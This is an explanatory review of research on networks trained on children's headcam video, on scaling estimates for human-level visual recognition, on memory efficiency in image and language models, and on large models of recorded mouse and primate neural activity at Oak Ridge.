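Still frames say little about actions. Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, therefore trained networks on short clips, using masked autoencoders. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts about 4.3 seconds. The procedure divides it into 2,048 small blocks, each 14 by 14 pixels and two frames deep, and hides a random 90% of them. From the roughly 205 visible blocks, the network predicts the pixels in the hidden ones. Training reduces the average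 squared error,

L = average of (predicted pixel − true pixel)² over the hidden blocks

Learning how arms move helps a model predict a hidden arm in the middle of a gesture. The method also needs only cropping and flipping, whereas the 2020 networks relied on unrealistic colour distortions.

The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network on 10 or 50 labelled clips per action, instead of adding a linear readout. They tested it on Something-Something, which has 174 scripted actions that people perform with many different objects, and on Kinetics, which has 700 kinds of action.

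As a control, they trained a second network on 200 hours of Kinetics clips, about as much video as they had from S. These YouTube clips are far more varied than one child's home life, yet the two networks performed about equally well on both tests, even the one drawn from Kinetics. A network trained on all 1,330 hours of Kinetics did better than either. Adding A's and Y's video to S's did not help, perhaps because some of the added video was too dark.

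A network trained only on S's still frames did much worse on Something-Something but came closer on Kinetics, where a single frame is often enough to identify the action. Something-Something is therefore better evidence that the video-trained networks had learned about movement. Even on Something-Something, the video-trained network's outputs showed little grouping by action until it was trained on labelled examples. With 50 examples per action, the right answer was among its top five guesses 56% of the time for ten simple actions that most children can name by 30 months, and 64% of the time for the other actions.

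Video training also improved recognition of objects in still images. After further training on 2% of ImageNet's labelled images, the network trained on S's clips scored 69% on ImageNet, against 57% for one trained on S's still frames. The improvement was largest on stylised images and sketches, which suggests that the video-trained network relied more on shape and less on texture. But the video method also hid 90% of each frame instead of 80%, so movement may not explain the whole difference.

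### Linking words to images

The best-known of the headcam studies appeared in *Science*. Wai Keen Vong led it, and Orhan was a co-author. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of S's video, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Contrastive training then moved a frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and moved mismatched pairs apart. In the standard form of this method, the error for frame i is

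L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences matter. The error falls when a frame is closer to its own utterance than to the others.

A single utterance is ambiguous, because a child may hear "there's the ball" with a ball, a floor and a chair in view. Over many utterances, balls appear with the word "ball" more consistently than floors or chairs do.

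The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four images and taking the image closest to the word as its choice. Psychologists test young children in a similar way.

| Network | Frames from S's video (22 words) | Objects on white (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on S's frames and utterances | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained image network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
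| CLIP (400 million image-text pairs from the web) | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear readout trained on labels | 81.6% | 90.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Shuffling the utterances removed almost all of the learning, so the network did depend on the timing of the words. It came close to CLIP on S's own frames, but the second column makes that less impressive. CLIP was nearly perfect on clean pictures, so its 66.7% on S's frames probably reflects how cluttered and ambiguous they are. On the same clean pictures, S's network got only 16 of the 64 words right more than half the time. Some of those words had occurred just three times in training.

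The network did badly on "toy", which covers things that look very different from each other, and on "hand". S's family mostly said "hand" while S was playing with sand, so the network associated the word with sand.

The *Popular Science* article *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* quotes Lake's conclusion that "we can get more with just learning than commonly thought." The results support this for common words in familiar surroundings.

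### From networks to children

In *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, argues that these networks and children differ too much in experience and learning resources for the results to justify conclusions about innate knowledge of language. He also cites evidence that networks lack human biases. For example, unlike networks, children exposed only to a degraded language can create a well-structured one. Networks also learn impossible languages about as easily as possible ones. These examples concern the structure of language, so they are weaker evidence against a claim about matching nouns to objects, but the mismatch in learning conditions affects that claim too.

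Vong's network had some advantages over a child, since it received written transcripts with the word boundaries marked and went through the same recordings many times. But it had only about 1% of S's waking hours, and it could not touch anything or choose where to look. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that the standard method they used to adjust their networks' weights is biologically implausible. They say that their results may therefore overestimate what a brain could learn, and that people may need more innate bias than the networks do. But a learner that could act for itself might do better than their passive networks.

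The 2020 paper already partly answers Bowers. Orhan and colleagues wanted to measure what is learnable "in principle" and did not require a psychologically or biologically plausible method. His objection doesn't refute this narrower claim, but the claim doesn't establish how children learn. Vong and colleagues likewise say that their network could make real progress without more sophisticated mechanisms, but that their results do not rule those mechanisms out.

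*Beyond Learnability*, a commentary by the developmental psychologist Lei Yuan, is sympathetic to the 2024 paper with Lake. Yuan credits the paper with showing "computational plausibility" and suggests that cropping and altering images partly imitates the many views a child gets of one object. Infants' blurry vision may even help them notice the overall shapes that similar things share.

SAYCam's recordings start when the children are about six months old. Infants that age can already tell dogs from birds, so networks trained on SAYCam can't show that experience alone explains the earliest categories.

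### Newer recordings

SAYCam's poor picture quality and small number of families left room for hope that better recordings would close the gap with ImageNet. So far they haven't. The BabyView dataset has 868 hours of sharper video from 31 children, with a taller field of view that takes in both adults' faces and the child's hands. Long and colleagues trained the same recent algorithm, DINOv2, on several datasets and tested it with a linear readout on ImageNet:

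| Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| SAYCam | 52.5% |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% |
| SAYCam and all of BabyView | 53.3% |
| Ego4D | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 77.6% |

Adults' headcam video gave barely better results, so the difficulty seems to come from everyday first-person video in general, not from the child's view. Training on SAYCam had given about 25% on this test in 2020. The recordings are essentially the same, so most of the improvement since then must come from better algorithms and larger networks.

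For language, by contrast, a small model trained on BabyView transcripts scored about as well on a grammar test as one trained on the same amount of carefully transcribed family speech (63.5% and 63.7%, where guessing gives 50%). Training on about 14 times as much of the family speech raised the score to 78.3%.

Researchers are now using BabyView to examine assumptions behind the earlier work. Vong's method works only if people often talk about what the child can see. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) measures how often they do, in 325 hours of recordings from 19 children. In *Learning visual cognition*, Aw (2025) trains networks on BabyView to test whether they can learn the "core knowledge" of objects and agents that some psychologists consider innate. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), children are still better than today's best multimodal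 models at connecting language to the world from limited input.

*Objects Before Words* (2026) tested a bias more directly by adding it to a network, which tracked individual objects before linking them to words. On a 15-category version of the test with S's frames, this network scored only 2.6 points higher than Vong's.

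## How much data and scale are needed, and the work at Oak Ridge

The networks in the headcam studies learned from at most a few hundred hours of video, far less than a child sees in a year. They may have fallen short of human performance because the algorithms learn inefficiently, or only because the networks had seen too little video. Orhan ran two scaling experiments to try to find out which. In each, he trained many networks on different amounts of video and extrapolated the trend to human performance. The first experiment suggested that reaching it would take about a million years of video, or even a billion, while the second, two years later, suggested 2.3 years.

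### Enlarging only the data

Orhan's first experiment, in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), combined five datasets into 1,301 hours of video, or about 54 days. About half of it was films, which he included because people often watch them. SAYCam supplied about 500 hours, and the rest came from adults' headcams. He used temporal classification and DINO to train convolutional networks on the whole collection and on continuous stretches containing 10%, 1% and 0.1% of it.

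Orhan tested his networks on ImageNet. In an earlier study, two trained people had 13 labelled examples of each category and five guesses per picture. They got 5.1% and 12.0% of the pictures wrong, so Orhan took 90% accuracy as human level. He fine-tuned his networks on the same number of labelled images per category, about 1% of ImageNet's training set. Networks trained on all 1,301 hours of video reached 42.6% accuracy with temporal classification and 43.7% with DINO.

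He then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the hours of video, h:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ h

Here b is the number of percentage points gained each time the amount of video increases tenfold. For temporal classification, the published estimate implies that b is about 7. Gaining the remaining 47 points would then require almost seven tenfold increases, from 54 days of video to nearly a million years. If b were 6, it would require about 12 million years of video.

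The table gives the years of video needed to reach 90%, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Labelled images | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of ImageNet | 0.9 million (0.2 to 6.7 million) | 1.4 billion (30 million to 300 billion) |
| 2% of ImageNet | 6,400 (900 to 90,900) | 2.3 million (0.1 to 200 million) |
| All of ImageNet, linear readout only | 3.9 (1.5 to 13.6) | 1,000 (46.5 to 300,000) |

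The last row is not a fair comparison with people, who never had 1.3 million labels. It is unclear which of the first two rows is the fairer comparison. The people in the earlier study had surely learned the names of many of the objects before it began, so the 1% condition puts the networks at a disadvantage. Doubling the labels reduced the estimates more than a hundredfold.

DINO's estimates are larger partly because it did well with little data. With only 1.3 hours of video, it was almost 9 points ahead of temporal classification, but with all the video the two were about equal. DINO's line is therefore shallower and reaches 90% only with more video.

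The confidence intervals are also valid only if the line stays straight when the amount of video grows a millionfold. Orhan expected returns to diminish near human level, which would make the estimates even larger. He also thought that video from one person would vary less than his mixture and that the networks might learn less from it.

He wrote that an empiricist could respond that children also touch things and move around, while a rationalist could call for more human-like inductive biases. Each would have to show that the extra information or the biases would be enough to close the gap. Orhan's next experiment instead used larger networks and larger images.

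### Enlarging the data, the network and the images

The 2021 networks were small compared with the human visual system. By Orhan's rough estimate, the brain has 100 trillion connections for vision, while these networks had at most 88 million weights. Their input images had about 50,000 pixels, while the eye has about 6 million colour-sensitive receptors.

In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan (2023) therefore varied all three factors. Adding the newly released Ego4D dataset, with headcam video from 923 people, brought the total to 4,971 hours. He trained 78 vision transformers, varying the amount of video from half an hour to the full collection, the network size from 22 million to 633 million weights, and the image size from 224 to 476 pixels on each side. All the networks were masked autoencoders, which hide four-fifths of each image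 and process only the rest, and this kept the experiment within an academic budget.

He fitted the results with a product of three terms:

accuracy = (αₙ log n + βₙ) · (α_d log d + β_d) · (α_r log r + β_r)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of weights, r is the number of pixels, and each α and β is a constant fitted to the results. Because the terms multiply, a larger network with larger images gains more from the same extra video. For example, if a small network gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in video, it would need 100 million times as much video to gain 40 points. A larger network with larger images that gains 10 points each time would need only 10,000 times as much for the same gain, and it may have fewer points left to gain because it starts from a higher score.

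| | Video | Weights | Image side | Accuracy, 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 pixels | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Forecast, all three doubled | 1.2 years | 1.3 billion | 672 pixels | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| Forecast, all three quadrupled | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 pixels | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The figure of 2.3 years, or about 20,000 hours, comes from the last row. It counts 24 hours a day, so it would be about 4.6 years for a child who is awake 12 hours a day. The forecast passes 90% only with 2% of the labels. It falls short with 1%, the condition that had produced the estimate of a million years.

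The two experiments are compatible and differ mainly in what Orhan allowed to increase. When he kept the network and images small and extended only the amount of video, the new data also gave estimates of 1 million to 100 million years.

A fourfold extrapolation is also much safer than a millionfold one, but this one has weaknesses. Orhan used the larger images only with the largest network, so the results can't show whether larger images help smaller networks in the way the formula assumes. The formula also has no upper limit. If all three factors doubled once more, the forecast with 2% of the labels would exceed 100%, so the trend has to flatten near the level the formula is meant to predict. Two alternative formulas gave broadly similar results.

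Recognising distorted pictures and sketches was harder. People average 72.3% on this test. Even with 25 times as much of everything, including 14.2 years of video, the forecast was 70.6% with the extra labels and 45.0% without them.

Nobody appears to have trained a network at the scale of the 20,000-hour forecast. Adding the BabyView video to SAYCam barely improved accuracy on ImageNet, which is a reason for caution. But the network and the images were not enlarged along with the data, so that comparison does not test the forecast.

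### HVM-1 and short internet clips

Orhan's own follow-up, *HVM-1* (Orhan, 2024), used the same 4,971 hours of video. Orhan trained two masked autoencoders, each with 633 million weights, on short clips instead of still frames. One used images 224 pixels on each side, and the other used 448. Neither the network nor the amount of video was larger than before, so HVM-1 can't confirm the forecast.

As in the study of S's clips, though, moving images seemed to help. With 2% of ImageNet's labels, the larger-image version scored 77.3%, compared with 71.0% for a network trained on still frames from the same video. Orhan suggested that human-level recognition "may be even easier than previously estimated". But the training settings also differed slightly, so he could not confidently attribute the improvement to movement.

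He also trained a network on all 1,330 hours of Kinetics, whose clips average about nine seconds. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with five guesses allowed on every test except the last.

| Test | HVM-1, 224 pixels | HVM-1, 448 pixels | Kinetics, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something, 10 examples per action | 41.8 | 41.7 | 45.1 |
| Something-Something, 50 examples | 67.7 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
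| Kinetics, 10 examples | 34.1 | 36.8 | 43.3 |
| Kinetics, 50 examples | 56.8 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| ImageNet, 2% of labels | 70.7 | 77.3 | 76.1 |
| Distorted ImageNet pictures | 35.6 | 40.2 | 41.0 |

Orhan calls HVM-1 competitive with the Kinetics network, which is fair for the version that uses larger images. But when the images were the same size, the Kinetics network did better on all six tests after training on about a quarter as much video. With only about 200 hours of each, Kinetics and S's video had been about equally useful, so the advantage of varied clips may grow with the amount of video.

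Like the networks trained on S's clips, HVM-1 processes only a few seconds of video at a time, so it can't learn from anything that takes many minutes to unfold, even though headcam recordings run that long without a cut.

Orhan, Wang and colleagues had earlier trained networks on different amounts of S's video and extrapolated the trend in action recognition. Both versions of HVM-1, trained on a larger mixture of video, did clearly better than that extrapolation. Video from many people may be more instructive than video from one child, or the details of training may have mattered.

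### How many exposures a memory needs

Learning to recognise kinds of objects takes a lot of experience, but people can remember a particular picture after seeing it once. In *Can deep learning match the efficiency of human visual long-term memory* (2022), Orhan repeated a 2008 memory experiment with networks instead of people. In the original experiment, people saw 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each, then had to say which of two pictures they had seen before. Orhan counted a network as correct if it assigned a higher probability to the picture from its training. Networks already trained on ImageNet or SAYCam performed close to chance after one exposure and needed about ten to match people. Networks without this earlier training needed dozens.

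A network four times larger scored 53.2% after one exposure, while the smaller one scored 51.4%, but the difference is within the margin of error. If each further quadrupling in size added about 2 points, a network would need about 10¹⁹ weights to match human performance, or 10,000 times the number of connections in the brain. This estimate is very rough, since at 4 points per quadrupling the network would need only 10¹³ weights.

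Language models did much better with sentences. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) tested 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. After one exposure to 600 new sentences, the models could nearly always tell those sentences from others, and they did better than people in a similar experiment from 1967. Most models needed three exposures to complete a sentence almost perfectly from its first half. Orhan tested forgetting in one model by continuing to train it on news articles. Its recall fell sharply over the first ten updates and then more slowly, but it could still complete some sentences almost perfectly after 100,000 updates.

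The two studies used different materials, and the largest language model was about 170 times the size of the main image network. The studies therefore can't show whether the language models did better because of their size, their earlier training or the advantages of text.

Orhan's published views on scaling vary with the task. In 2021, he saw reason to be optimistic about better algorithms and human-like biases. In April 2022, he wrote that scaling up data or models "might not be a feasible strategy" for matching the efficiency of human memory, and again called for better algorithms. By August 2023, he thought scaling could bring object recognition to human level "without any substantive inductive biases". The last two views are compatible, because a learner could need many exposures to remember one picture and still learn what dogs look like from a few years of video.

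### Recordings of brain activity at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, Orhan has turned from video to recordings of neurons, but he still assembles large datasets and trains general-purpose networks on them. On his homepage, he also lists a current interest in segmentation models for electron and light-sheet microscopy. These models mark out the separate structures in three-dimensional images.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, and in Orhan's main dataset a token is usually the number of spikes from one neuron in a 20-millisecond interval. A minute contains 3,000 such intervals, so recording 100 neurons for a minute yields 300,000 tokens. In *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding*, Azabou, Arora and colleagues (2023) instead treat each spike as a token, so a silent neuron produces no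 tokens rather than the stream of zeros it produces in Orhan's dataset.

Orhan and Feiyi Wang introduced this dataset in *The Neural Pile* (2025). It had about 476 billion tokens, of which 441 billion came from rodents and 34 billion from primates. The recordings came from existing datasets, most of them in a public archive called DANDI. Orhan's code repositories describe how to build the collection:

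1. Download each dataset and convert it to spike counts.
2. Cut long recording sessions into pieces of no more than 10 million tokens.
3. Combine the pieces, shuffle them and set aside 1% for testing.

The collection has since grown. The *neural-pile-rodent* repository now lists 453 billion tokens from 25 datasets of mouse and rat recordings, a third of them from a single dataset. The *neural-pile-primate* repository lists 40 billion, mostly from macaques, with some from people and a marmoset.

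These totals are not comparable with the size of a text collection, because most neurons are silent much of the time. When Orhan divided the primate data into stretches of ten intervals, each from a single neuron, about half of the roughly 4 billion stretches contained no spikes.

Orhan and Wang also released models with 8 billion weights, trained on the Neural Pile, as a baseline for other groups. The models can take in 131,000 tokens at once, which would cover 100 neurons for about 26 seconds if each spike count took up one token. They are tested on how well they predict neural activity in held-out data. But long sessions are cut up before the data is shuffled, so pieces of the same session can end up in both the training and the test data. A good score would therefore not show that a model can predict neural activity in an animal it wasn't trained on.

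In a larger collaboration, Orhan and 20 co-authors used Oak Ridge's computing facilities to study how much size matters for such models. Their paper, *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice, which watched videos and images while free to run on a wheel. The researchers inferred the neurons' activity from a calcium signal measured 6 to 14 times a second. Each measurement of one neuron counts as a token, so a token covers several times as long as one in the Neural Pile. The recordings contain more than 150 billion tokens in total.

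The training resembles that of a masked autoencoder. It hides some of the neural activity, the video or the animal's behaviour, and the model predicts the hidden activity or behaviour from what remains. One model can therefore forecast neural activity, predict how neurons will respond to a video, or use their activity to estimate how fast the mouse is running and where it is looking.

The table gives the average correlation between predictions and measurements, where 1 would be perfect. There were 323 recording sessions in all.

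| Model size and data | Neural forecast from past activity | Neural forecast from past activity and video | Behaviour from neural activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million weights, 8 sessions | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 5 million, 323 sessions | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 80 million, 323 sessions | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 300 million, 323 sessions | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

More sessions helped models of every size, but increasing the size beyond 80 million weights added almost nothing. Willeke and colleagues conclude that the amount of data is now the main limit. The gains from added sessions support this, because models that were still improving can't already have reached the limit of what is predictable. The low correlations alone don't show it, because a neuron's response varies from trial to trial and no model could predict all of it.

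As in Orhan's 2023 experiment, the benefit of a larger model depended on the amount of data. Larger models needed a minimum amount of data to outperform smaller ones, and their lead then widened as the data increased. The results also raise doubts about whether the Neural Pile's models need 8 billion weights, because OmniMouse stopped improving at a hundredth of that size. But the Neural Pile has recordings from several species and many brain regions, so its models may have more to learn.

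More recordings of the same kind may not be enough. Willeke and colleagues think the videos the mice watched may have been too similar, and they call for richer tasks and more varied stimuli. OmniMouse also learns a separate set of numbers for every neuron, so each new recording makes the model larger and increases the computation needed to train it. The researchers suggest that richer data might one day produce sudden new abilities, as they say has happened in language models, but the improvements they measured were gradual.
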